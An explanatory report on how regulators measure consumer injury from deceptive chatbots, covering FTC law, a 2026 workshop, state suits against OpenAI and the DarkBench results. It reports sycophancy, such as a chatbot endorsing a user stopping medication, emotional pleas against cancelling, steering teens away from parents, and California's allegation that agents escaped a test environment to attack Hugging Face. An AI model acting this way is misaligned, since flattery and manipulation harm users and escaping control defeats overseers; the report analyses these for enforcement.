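# Measuring the damage done by deceptive or manipulative chatbots for enforcement

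## What the law requires an agency to measure

Consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive customers or treat them unfairly, and public agencies can sue those that do. In the United States, the main federal agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares the work with state attorneys general. Chatbots have given these agencies a new kind of conduct to judge, text that a program generates in private and differently for each user. To measure the damage, an agency has to estimate how many people were exposed to the conduct, what it changed for them, what it cost them, and how much a court should order the company to pay. The methods come mostly from older cases about advertising and subscription billing, and some suit chatbots better than others.

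A hypothetical case shows why the damage done by a deceptive chatbot is hard to measure. A company sells a companion chatbot, a program for ongoing personal conversation, at $20 a month. The sign-up page promises "honest advice, even when it's hard to hear." A subscriber tells the chatbot she has decided to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets because she feels fine, and it replies that she knows her own body best. Some weeks later she says she wants to cancel, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her. The cancellation link is four menus down. She stays another six months, pays $120, spends most evenings in the app and ends up in hospital. The company has two million other subscribers, and nobody knows how many of them had similar conversations.

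The sign-up promise may be deceptive, which means likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Omissions and practices can also be deceptive. A practice can be unfair even if it involves no falsehood, provided it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The buried link is a dark pattern, a design that leads people into choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull introduced that term in 2010, according to Wilson's *Is There a Light at The End of the Dark-Pattern Tunnel?* (2023), and by 2022 FTC staff had sorted dark patterns into four groups: those that create false beliefs, those that hide or delay important information, those that lead to unauthorised charges, and those that obscure privacy choices.

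The reply about the tablets is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The plea not to leave is closer to manipulation, influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own judgment. Neither word appears in section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. An agency suing over flattery under section 5 must therefore show that the flattery made a promise false, or that it caused the kind of injury the unfairness test covers. The border between manipulation and ordinary salesmanship is also blurred. Wilson quotes two legal scholars, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, who separate dark patterns, which push a person into something inconsistent with her preferences, from marketing, which tries to change those preferences. Six months of nightly conversation with a chatbot could plausibly change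 some of a person's preferences and push her to act against others.

### Four questions that need different numbers

Consumer injury is the harm a business practice does to consumers, in money, time, health or otherwise. An agency uses harm figures to decide at least four things: whether the company broke the law, how much to refund, how large a penalty to ask for, and whether to bring the case at all. A figure that settles one of these questions can be useless for another.

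The FTC's complaint against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, gives an example of a number that measures the violation. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, recounted the allegations that the company advertised 98.3% accuracy while its own tests on non-academic writing showed 53.2%. The gap is strong evidence that the claim was false, but it doesn't show what buyers lost. For a chatbot, the nearest counterpart is prevalence, the share of conversations, messages or users in which a behaviour occurs.

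To seek redress, meaning money or other relief that makes up for consumers' losses, an agency has to identify the exposed users, the people who met the practice at issue, and calculate the net revenue from them, which is what they paid minus refunds already made. It also has to describe the but-for world, the situation that would have existed without the unlawful practice. If the subscriber would have cancelled on the day she first tried, her loss in fees is $120. If she would have stayed anyway, the plea and the buried link cost her nothing in fees, regardless of any harm the bad advice did to her health. In some deception cases, the agency doesn't have to prove reliance person by person. Once it has shown widespread material deception, courts presume that buyers relied on it unless the defendant proves otherwise.

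A company that breaks the law may have to pay the government a civil penalty, which is usually calculated per violation and does not depend on consumers' losses. Section 5, codified as *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*, requires a court setting certain penalties to weigh culpability, past conduct, ability to pay, the effect on the business, and whatever else justice may require. The court can consider consumer losses only under that last factor. The FTC's 2025 settlement with Amazon over subscriptions totaled $2.5 billion. Mufarrige counted more than $1.5 billion of that as money for consumers, and the other $1 billion was a civil penalty.

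To choose cases, an agency needs a rougher estimate of how much injury a lawsuit could stop or repair, made before it has seen the company's records. In opening remarks at a workshop on informational injury (FTC, 2017), the speaker argued that government does the most good when it addresses actual or likely substantial injury and leaves trivial or hypothetical harms alone. An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten may be good enough for ranking investigations, but no court would order refunds based on it.

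### Proving deception and proving unfairness

Deception is the easier of the two to establish, because the agency does not have to show that the practice actually misled anyone or caused a loss. The FTC (1983) set out the elements in its Deception Statement, a letter to Congress on which the agency still relies. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

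Showing that a claim is material takes the place of proving injury. The Commission reasoned that if people would probably have chosen differently had they known the truth, injury is probable too, so "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept." Fair (2019) wrote in an outline of advertising law that the Commission "need not prove actual injury to consumers." In many cases it doesn't need outside evidence of materiality either, because it presumes that express claims are material, along with claims that significantly involve health or safety and, depending on the facts, claims about a product's central characteristics. Where no presumption applies, the Commission may look for a price premium over a comparable product without the advertised feature, a reliable consumer survey or credible testimony.

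The "honest advice" promise in the example would probably count as an express claim about the product's central feature. The company's best reply would be that the promise was puffery, the obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously and that the FTC generally leaves alone. When a seller aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. A promise that a software engineer would discount might well mislead a lonely fourteen-year-old. This reasoning can support a finding that injury is likely, but it does not establish the size of the injury, so the refund calculation has to start from the beginning.

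Injury is part of what makes a practice unfair under the FTC Act. Since 1994, section 5(n) has barred the FTC from calling a practice unfair unless it meets three conditions: it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress took these conditions from the Unfairness Statement, a letter in which the FTC (1980) explained to two senators how it understood its powers. The letter remains the best guide to what each condition means.

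On substantial injury, the Commission wrote that it would disregard trivial or speculative harms and that most cases would involve money. A footnote adds that a small loss per person can count as substantial when it falls on very many people, as can a serious risk of concrete harm that has not yet happened. For example, $5 in unwanted fees from each of two million subscribers adds up to $10 million. The same reasoning covers rare but grave harms. If one user in 100,000 comes to serious physical harm, a chatbot with ten million users has about a hundred such cases, and an agency could base a claim on the risk before finding them all. The letter sets no threshold in dollars or in number of people.

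Health and safety risks can support a finding of unfairness without any financial loss. The FTC's example was a company that distributed free razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. But the FTC wrote that emotional impact and other subjective harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair," referring to advertisements that offend some viewers' tastes or beliefs. It left a narrow exception for extreme cases with clearly demonstrated tangible injury, and pointed to the federal ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. This may be the most important passage in the letter for companion chatbots. Loneliness, distress or attachment alone would make a weak federal case, and an agency would do better to document what came with them, such as lost sleep, missed treatment, hospital visits or money spent.

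The Commission requires that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury because it prefers to let markets correct themselves. It expects people to compare products and drop the bad ones, and it steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to their doing so. One of its examples was a furnace company whose servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owner agreed to buy. Another was the sale of fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients, which it described as undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. A footnote limits that idea to "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury." A chatbot company will answer that anyone can close an app. To rebut this, an agency would want evidence that users cannot tell flattery from an honest assessment, or figures on how many people tried to leave and stayed after a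 plea like the one in the example.

An agency must measure the benefits of a practice as well as the harm. The Commission said it would condemn a practice only if it is "injurious in its net effects," and it also counts the costs of a remedy, including reduced incentives to innovate. Companion chatbots comfort some of their users, and the warmth that makes bad medical advice persuasive may be what other subscribers pay for. The agency cannot substitute public policy for this measurement. The 1980 letter allowed a clear and established policy to decide some cases by itself, but section 5(n) lets the Commission treat policy as evidence and forbids it to make policy the primary basis of its finding.

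### Which laws allow refunds and penalties

Proving deception or unfairness used to lead fairly directly to refunds. For decades the FTC sued in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises injunctions, and judges also ordered defendants to repay consumers. Section 13(b) was the agency's main tool in court, as Chopra and Levine noted in *The Case for Resurrecting the FTC Act's Penalty Offense Authority*. The Supreme Court ended this practice on April 22, 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a payday loan case in which the lower court had ordered $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement (the surrender of unlawful gains). The justices held unanimously that section 13(b) does not authorise such monetary relief. An FTC lawsuit based only on sections 5 and 13(b) can still stop a practice, but it can no longer recover money for the people harmed.

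Section 19 of the Act still allows refunds by two routes. If a company breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, the agency can go straight to court for redress. If no rule covers the conduct, the agency must first win a final cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The second route is slow and requires something close to proof of bad faith, which may be hard to show for behaviour that emerged from training a model and that no employee wrote. Under either route, the court may order refunds, damages or the cancellation of contracts as needed to redress consumers' injury, but it may not award punitive damages, so the amount must be based on consumers' losses.

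The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010 gives the FTC a quicker route to refunds and penalties in subscription cases. An online seller that keeps charging customers until they cancel must disclose all material terms before taking payment details, obtain express informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. Congress gave a breach of ROSCA the same consequences as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek refunds and civil penalties together. In the invented case, ROSCA covers the cancellation link four menus down but does not obviously cover the advice about the tablets. The FTC tried a broader reading in 2021 against MoviePass, a cinema subscription company, alleging that undisclosed obstacles to using the service were themselves hidden material terms. It would be harder to argue that a chatbot's undisclosed tendency to flatter is a material term. The best federal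 route to refunds and penalties therefore depends on billing practices, although much of the harm that worries people about chatbots happens in the conversation.

Chopra and Levine explain that first offences under section 5 usually bring no penalties. The agency can seek them only if the defendant breached an existing order, knowingly breached a rule, or engaged in a practice that the defendant knew was unlawful and that the agency had already condemned in a litigated order.

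State law is looser on nearly all of these points. Every state has a statute against deceptive or unfair trade practices, and many are modelled on section 5. Neither *AMG* nor section 5(n) binds a state attorney general suing under one of these statutes. Most of them allow restitution, and many allow civil penalties for a first violation. In December 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia joined the FTC's subscription case against Uber in an amended complaint that seeks civil penalties, as Mufarrige noted. States also brought the 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI.

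Many states have kept an older test of unfairness, which asks whether conduct offends public policy or is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous. The law firm Ellis & Winters (2014) complained that North Carolina's version was "no more than a list of adjectives" that could not predict the outcome of a case, and urged the state's courts to adopt the federal requirement of an injury that the plaintiff could not reasonably avoid. Chopra and Levine write that most other enforcers have rejected the FTC's test and that it has hampered the FTC. A state that uses the older test may be able to establish unfairness with much less evidence of injury, but it will still need a careful figure if it wants restitution.

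### The FTC's 2026 workshop on measuring injury

The FTC's *Workshop on Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy*, held on February 26, 2026, examined how to quantify injuries and benefits. Its agenda covered personal data rather than chatbots, with topics ranging from data breaches to behavioural advertising and privacy preferences, but the problems are similar. According to *FTC Signals Renewed Focus on Quantifying Privacy Harms and Benefits* (2026), by the law firm Perkins Coie, Chairman Andrew Ferguson opened with three questions: how the agency should value personal data, how it can establish harm when consumers often do not know how companies collect their data or profit from it, and how its decisions can survive in court without a good understanding of the harms and benefits of behavioural advertising. The second question applies to chatbots almost unchanged, because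 a user who mistook flattery for an honest opinion has no reason to complain about it.

FTC economist Daniel Wood drew a distinction that matches the legal one in the agency's *Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data Driven Economy Presentation Slides*. In a deception case, an economist determines the injury from the value of the one attribute the seller misrepresented. In an unfairness case, the economist needs the value of the whole practice to consumers to determine whether costs outweigh benefits. Economists measure such values as willingness to pay, the most a person would give to get something, or willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give it up.

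Wood then showed how an average can mislead. A free service promises not to share users' data but sells it anyway. Each person gets some value *v* from the service and bears some cost *c* from the sharing. People whose *v* is less than *c* use the service only because of the lie, and each loses *c* − *v*. If 1,000 people value the service at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the sharing costs each of them $10, about 100 are worse off, by $5 on average, and the injury is $500. If the sharing instead costs half of them $20 and the other half nothing, the average cost is still $10 and about 100 people are still worse off, but they lose $10 on average and the injury doubles to $1,000. Harm from a deceptive chatbot may be at least as unequal, with most users barely affected and a few hurt badly, so an agency that multiplied an average loss by the number of users could greatly underestimate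 the injury.

Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University presented experiments that give an idea of how precise such work can be. Since 2013 Facebook has withheld advertisements from a random 0.5% of its users. Collis and colleagues asked users with and without advertisements how much money they would accept to give up Facebook for a month. Those without advertisements wanted $31.95 and those with them wanted $31.04, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the study could reliably detect only differences of at least $3.18 a month. It could easily have missed a real injury of $2 a month, which would total $200 million a month across 100 million users. The 1980 letter treats that kind of small harm to many people as substantial.

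Direct questions about value worked less well. When the researchers created a market for personal data, the median asking price was $750, and a quarter of people wanted more than $10,000. Collis interpreted those highest answers as refusals to sell rather than real prices. The advice in the FTC slides was to put less weight on absolute dollar figures and compare valuations between groups. That is a sound way to show that an effect exists, but a court deciding on redress will eventually want a dollar amount.

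*FTC's “Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits” Workshop* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026) reports that Alessandro Acquisti of MIT argued that privacy harms are largely intangible, while the benefits of technology are tangible and easy to count. If so, acting only on what can be counted would favour the defendant from the start. The privacy group EPIC (2026) asked the FTC in its comments to broaden both its quantitative and its qualitative ideas of injury. In *Closing Remarks for the Federal Trade Commission's Workshop on Injuries & Benefits*, Mufarrige (2026) instead warned against speculation about a "parade of horribles" and cited section 5(n) for the duty to weigh likely injury against benefits.

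The agency had already acted on that view in a case about generative AI. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce large numbers of product reviews without regard to accuracy. According to Mufarrige, one stated reason was that the unfairness count did not allege enough facts to show likely injury and did not account for the obvious benefits of AI. Yet VanDruff and Cahill observe that in recent data security cases the FTC has still brought unfairness claims where it could not quantify the injury precisely. The two positions are compatible because Section 5(n) requires likely and substantial injury, which an agency can show with good evidence of risk and scale, without a dollar total.

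For chatbots, the companies hold much of that evidence. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they evaluate and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the Act, which lets it demand information for studies.

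## Defining the violation and the people exposed to it

The orders also went to Alphabet, Snap, xAI and Meta's subsidiary Instagram. Among other things, the FTC asked all seven companies how they make money from user engagement and how they enforce their age limits. Even with such records, an agency has to decide whose harm to count, and that depends on the legal theory it pleads.

Suppose the subscriber in the opening example had paid for two months before she first tried to cancel. If the agency proves that the "honest advice" promise was false and that she would not have joined without it, she lost all eight months of fees, or $160. If it proves only that the company obstructed her cancellation, she lost $120. If it proves only that the chatbot gave medical advice it had no right to give, she lost the cost of the hospital stay and perhaps no fees. Some of the other two million subscribers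 saw the promise but never tried to cancel, and others tried to cancel but never asked about their health.

### The 2026 state lawsuits

State attorneys general have brought the main chatbot cases so far. They were not going to wait for the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman, and pleads ten counts. Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the other six range from defective design to public nuisance. Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, restitution, surrender of profits, damages and an injunction. On September 28 it also asked the court for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's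 *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

OpenAI answered that it had built protection for minors into its products. In a statement in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), the company cited a tool that predicts users' ages, a more protective version of ChatGPT for users whose age is uncertain, and monitoring tools for parents.

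In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general also began a wider investigation of OpenAI, which told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by the newsletter writer theinnovationattorney, reports that 42 attorneys general served a subpoena for documents on sycophancy and on how OpenAI engages and retains users. An agency would need those records to argue that the company chose flattery for commercial reasons.

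Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits on October 14. The states filed separately but share counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints and many similarities to the claims that Meta settled in August. The states are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News's *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate.

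Arizona's case against OpenAI shows how a single lawsuit can involve several groups of exposed users. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, from the Arizona Attorney General, describes a deception about ChatGPT's safety, which exposed the people who encountered OpenAI's safety claims. Arizona also alleges, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends. That allegation concerns teenagers who confided in the chatbot, including a smaller group whom it steered away from other people. For this smaller group, the but-for world is a conversation in which the chatbot suggests talking to a parent, and the injury may be that they didn't get help. The number of violations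 could exceed the number of people injured in either group, because Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act makes a deceptive practice unlawful whether or not it misled or damaged anyone.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers reduces exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. A spokesperson added that the company wants policies for the whole industry and "not just one company."

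The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safeguards around its experiments. It also alleges that hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Like the similar figures the FTC used against Workado, this gap is evidence about the company's claims but does not show how much users lost.

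California can claim public nuisance without showing that each user suffered a loss. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, and the usual remedy is to make the defendant stop it and clean up. The state therefore has to measure the size of the danger and the cost of removing it. California is also seeking restitution, surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants under its Unfair Competition Law. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Florida also pleads public nuisance, but over harm from conversations, so it would have to show how common that harm is among Floridians.

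### False safety claims

The table lists five theories an agency might use against a chatbot company. Florida's complaint contains versions of the first three. It cites bad medical and tax advice as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, but it has no separate count for practising a profession without a licence and none about subscription billing.

| Theory | Exposed users | But-for world |
|---|---|---|
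| False safety claims | People who met the claim before they joined or while deciding to stay, and parents who relied on it | The company drops the claim or tells the truth |
| Hidden sycophancy or human-like design | People who used a version with the trait and did not know about it | The company discloses the trait (deception) or removes it (unfairness) |
| Unfairly addictive design | People who used the chatbot while the feature was on | The same chatbot without the feature, or with it off by default |
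| Unlicensed professional advice | People who received individual medical, legal or similar advice | The chatbot declines and refers the user elsewhere |
| Subscription traps | Customers who paid without informed consent or after trying to leave | Clear terms and a working cancel button |

Under a false-claim theory, the agency has to trace where the claim appeared. One statement Florida calls false is "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default," and the state cites posts on OpenAI's LinkedIn account as examples of safety messages to families. Many Floridians have presumably used ChatGPT without seeing those posts. If the posts were the only evidence, the exposed group would be small, and the presumption of reliance, which depends on widespread deception, would be hard to invoke. Florida would do better to show that OpenAI repeated the message in places most users pass through, such as sign-up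 screens and app store pages, and to get the company's view counts.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or that it could cause behavioural addiction in teenagers. Everyone who used the product without a warning is exposed to such an omission, which in Florida means millions of people by the state's estimate. But a larger exposed group does not necessarily mean more injury. If 100,000 people saw a false claim and it persuaded 20% of them to join, that is 20,000 people. If two million people received no warning, and a warning would have put off 1% of them, that is also 20,000. However, a survey can measure a 20% effect far more easily than a 1% effect.

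The person misled by a safety claim may not be the person harmed. For example, a parent might read that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and let a fifteen-year-old use it. A survey that asks only account holders whether they relied on the claim would miss a parent who has no account. Florida covers both by alleging that consumers relied on the safety claims and that minors were harmed.

The agency must also choose what to compare the false claim with. If OpenAI had said nothing about teenage safety, many teenagers would have used ChatGPT anyway, so the claim might have made little difference. If it had told parents about the risks Florida alleges, more of them might have refused to let their children use it. If the product had been as safe as OpenAI said, the teenagers could have used it without being injured. A deception claim supports a comparison with silence or the truth. Comparison with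 a safer product belongs to a design claim, which Florida also makes, alleging that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features.

### Sycophancy and human-like design

Florida alleges that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotive language falsely represent it as having human characteristics. Since those appear in almost every conversation, nearly all users are exposed. The false belief is hard to identify, because most adults know that ChatGPT is software, and OpenAI will probably argue that no reasonable person thinks otherwise. An agency might do better to allege that users form a narrower belief, that when the chatbot praises a business plan, it has assessed the plan. Someone can believe this while knowing that the chatbot is a machine, and researchers can test whether the belief is true. The agency could also show more easily that this belief matters to a purchase,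 since advice is much of what people pay for.

Sycophancy varies from one version of a model to the next, so the agency can use release dates to identify who was exposed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of release because it was too flattering. The people exposed are those who used the update in those few days, and the previous version can serve as the but-for world. Few cases are this clear. A model that flatters its users a little for two years may do more total damage than one that flatters them grossly for a week, and there may be no earlier version without the trait.

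The choice between deception and unfairness determines what the agency compares the actual outcome with. Under deception, the wrong is that the company hid the chatbot's tendency to agree with users, so the agency compares what happened with what would have happened if users had known. Some would have paid less or left, and others would have stayed and discounted the praise. Under unfairness, the wrong can be the tendency itself, and the comparison is with a chatbot that would have told the subscriber to ring her doctor about the tablets. Only the second comparison includes the harm to users who would have seen the disclosure and ignored it.

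### Design that prolongs use

Florida's allegation about "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" needs to be tied to particular features. One candidate in the complaint is memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 and turned it on by default. Florida alleges that it draws users further in by simulating a personal connection. Account settings would show who had memory on and when. In the but-for world, OpenAI leaves memory off until the user turns it on. Some users would have done so, so the agency cannot attribute all the extra hours to the default.

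A comparison with no chatbot at all would be easier to calculate, but it would wrongly count an hour of help with algebra as an hour of injury. Treating the average user as typical would make the opposite mistake and overlook harm to a minority. Levy reported OpenAI's reply that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Both statements could be true while a minority is in serious trouble. For example, if 95% of teenagers spent 8 minutes a day and 5% spent 140 minutes, the average would be 14.6 minutes.

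The figures also depend on whom the company counts as a teenager. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13, below OpenAI's minimum age. A child who gave a false birth date may be missing from figures about teenagers, so before accepting an average, an agency should ask how OpenAI determined users' ages. It would also want the full distribution of daily use, broken down by age and by whether each feature was on.

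### Professional advice and subscriptions

Under a licensing theory, the violation is practising medicine, law or another restricted profession by giving advice without a licence, whether or not the advice was any good. Only people who asked for individual advice and got it are exposed, so the agency has to distinguish general information ("high blood pressure often has no symptoms") from advice to a particular person ("you can stop taking your tablets").

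The harm to those people depends heavily on what they would have done without the chatbot. Florida cites a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which the state describes as finding that people who used AI got the wrong diagnosis as often as people trying to diagnose themselves. That result suggests that the chatbot did little extra harm on average if the subscriber would otherwise have relied on her own judgment, but the harm could be large if she would otherwise have called a doctor. An average could also hide opposite errors. Florida recounts that two users in the study described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, and the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The medical advice endangered only the second user.

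An agency can avoid the licensing question by suing over how the company advertised its advice. The FTC did this in 2024 with DoNotPay, which sold a service it called a robot lawyer. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In a deception case like this, the people exposed are those who saw the advertising, including subscribers who never asked a legal question.

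Subscription traps are much simpler to define. People who use a free version aren't exposed, and billing records identify the rest. The company should know who opened the cancellation page, who gave up, and how many payments it collected afterwards. A chatbot complicates this only when customers try to cancel in conversation. A subscriber who tells the chatbot she wants to leave may never reach the cancellation page, so an agency that searches only the page logs would miss her.

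### The FTC's proposed statement on steering AI outputs

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that bears on hidden design choices. The statement applies section 5's ban on deception to companies that market AI systems (FTC, 2026). The FTC reasons that people expect such systems to be objective and accurate, partly because of what companies tell them and what the marketing implies. A company that distorts outputs to serve an undisclosed ideological objective could therefore be deceiving its customers.

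The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposed policy statement, with a deadline of July 31. Even a final policy statement only explains how the agency reads the law and does not bind a court. The FTC also uses the statement to argue that federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter their models' outputs, and it gives Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example.

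When it announced the proposal, the FTC described ideological distortion but did not mention flattery or engagement, so a company that trained its chatbot to flatter would not be clearly covered. The reasoning still fits that company well, even if its hidden objective is commercial, such as longer sessions, rather than ideological. Users expect an accurate answer, the company has skewed the answer for its own purposes, and users would want to know.

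The violation is less clear when nobody intended the bias. Companies often train models on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreement highly, so this training can make a model sycophantic. The term "undisclosed objective" describes this poorly. But an agency can prove deception without showing that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company that learned of the problem and kept advertising accurate advice would be in a worse position. Intent and knowledge matter later, when the agency seeks penalties or, in some cases, refunds.

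Sycophancy is in one respect easier to measure than political bias, because the agency doesn't need an agreed idea of a neutral answer, which many subjects lack. It can ask the model the same factual question twice, with the user leaning towards opposite answers, and check whether the model's answer follows the user.

That difference also affects the constitutional objections. A company could argue under the First Amendment that choosing how a model answers is an editorial decision, and that the government may not punish the company for holding the wrong views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media platforms, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. The agency's best reply is that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and that the violation is selling a product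 that differs from what the company advertised. Under this theory, the company could keep its model unchanged if it disclosed the tilt.

The reply is strongest when the company made an express promise. If the agency instead infers a promise of neutrality from general marketing, officials end up judging which answers are objective, which is close to what the Court warned against. Sycophancy raises less of this problem, because the agency can object to an answer that changes with the user's opinion without taking a side on that opinion. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that it does.

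A separate objection is that the terms are too vague. A company is entitled to fair notice of what the law forbids, and "ideological," "objective" and "distort" could describe almost any training decision, including one to make a model politer. The FTC can answer that section 5 has always used general terms and that companies can protect themselves by not claiming more than they deliver. That answer is reasonable for a specific claim such as "honest advice, even when it's hard to hear," but weaker for an implied promise of objectivity, unless the agency also explains how it would test whether a company had broken that promise.

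### Could users have avoided the harm?

For an unfairness claim under federal law, the agency must also show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Florida pleads both this test and the older, looser test of immoral or oppressive conduct, which suggests that it expects a dispute over whether users could have avoided the harm. Under *Orkin Exterminating v. FTC*, a 1988 appeals court decision, consumers can avoid an injury if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to prevent it, or if they know of a way to limit the damage afterwards. A user who can close the app at any time has the means to prevent the injury, so the dispute is usually about whether she had reason to anticipate it.

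A coalition led by the Pennsylvania Attorney General and three others wrote to 13 chatbot companies asking for clear warnings to consumers, safety testing and recall procedures. How much a warning helps depends on what users can do with it. "This chatbot can make mistakes" is useful to someone with a tax question, who can look up the rule. It is less useful against flattery, because random mistakes and a consistent bias towards the user's opinion call for different precautions. A user cannot tell from a single reply whether the chatbot agreed with her because she was right. She could check every answer elsewhere, but then she would get little benefit from the service.

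A warning also changes the dates of exposure. Suppose a company hides its chatbot's sycophancy for a year and then displays a prominent notice to all users. The omission claim covers use during the first year, and later use by anyone who did not see or understand the notice. An unfairness claim could cover both years if the notice left users with no practical way to protect themselves. Companies will say that their terms of service already contain warnings. Florida answers that the terms are take-it-or-leave-it and do not give people a reasonable chance to understand how ChatGPT works. The Deception Statement supports Florida's position insofar as it treats fine print as often too weak to correct a misleading impression.

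Children are assessed differently because the law does not expect them to judge risks as adults do, and because a parent could often have prevented the harm. In 2016 a federal judge held Amazon liable for charges that children had run up inside apps. Parents could not reasonably avoid charges they did not know were possible. For a chatbot, the assessment would similarly depend on what a parent knew and could control. It may differ for harm before and after September 2025, when OpenAI introduced parental controls. Florida alleges that the controls do little, because a child need not link an account to a parent's and parents receive alerts only in limited situations. It also alleges that the free version has no age check, while OpenAI says that it predicts users' ages and applies the protective version when in doubt. An agency could divide minors into those with linked accounts, those OpenAI's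 tool identified as minors, and those it classified as adults. The harm was probably hardest to avoid in the last group, because neither a parent nor the company's safeguards were involved.

Age and account type don't reveal which users are in crisis. An adult who could sensibly weigh a warning in March may be suicidal or delusional in June. The FTC's 1980 letter already treats undue influence over highly susceptible people as a reason not to leave matters to consumer choice. Some users may also have grown dependent on the chatbot by the time they have reason to leave it, which makes leaving harder. A chatbot company receives its users' messages, and some users say outright that they are in danger. The objection that a company cannot know which adults are vulnerable is therefore weaker for a chatbot than for a billboard, which everyone sees in the same form. For users who disclose that they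 are in danger, the agency can date exposure from the first message that should have prompted a different response.

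## Counting how often the chatbot misbehaved

An agency can read one user's chats to find out when she first got a bad reply. To estimate how many other users got similar replies, investigators can send the chatbot test prompts, use a subpoena or court order to get a sample of real conversations from the company, or collect chats from people who say the chatbot harmed them.

Test prompts show how the product behaves in a situation the investigators chose. That may be enough to prove that a promise of honest advice is false, but only the company's logs can show how many users were ever in that situation. Donated chats prove that the conduct happened to real people, and an agency can get them while the company is still fighting a subpoena for its logs.

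### Test prompts

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 14 models the same 660 prompts, designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern. Three AI models judged the 9,240 replies. On average, 48% contained the dark pattern in question, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The rate was highest, at 79%, for "sneaking," which means changing the meaning of a text the user wanted rephrased. It was 77% for "user retention," in which the model tries to build a sense of friendship, and lowest for sycophancy, at 13%.

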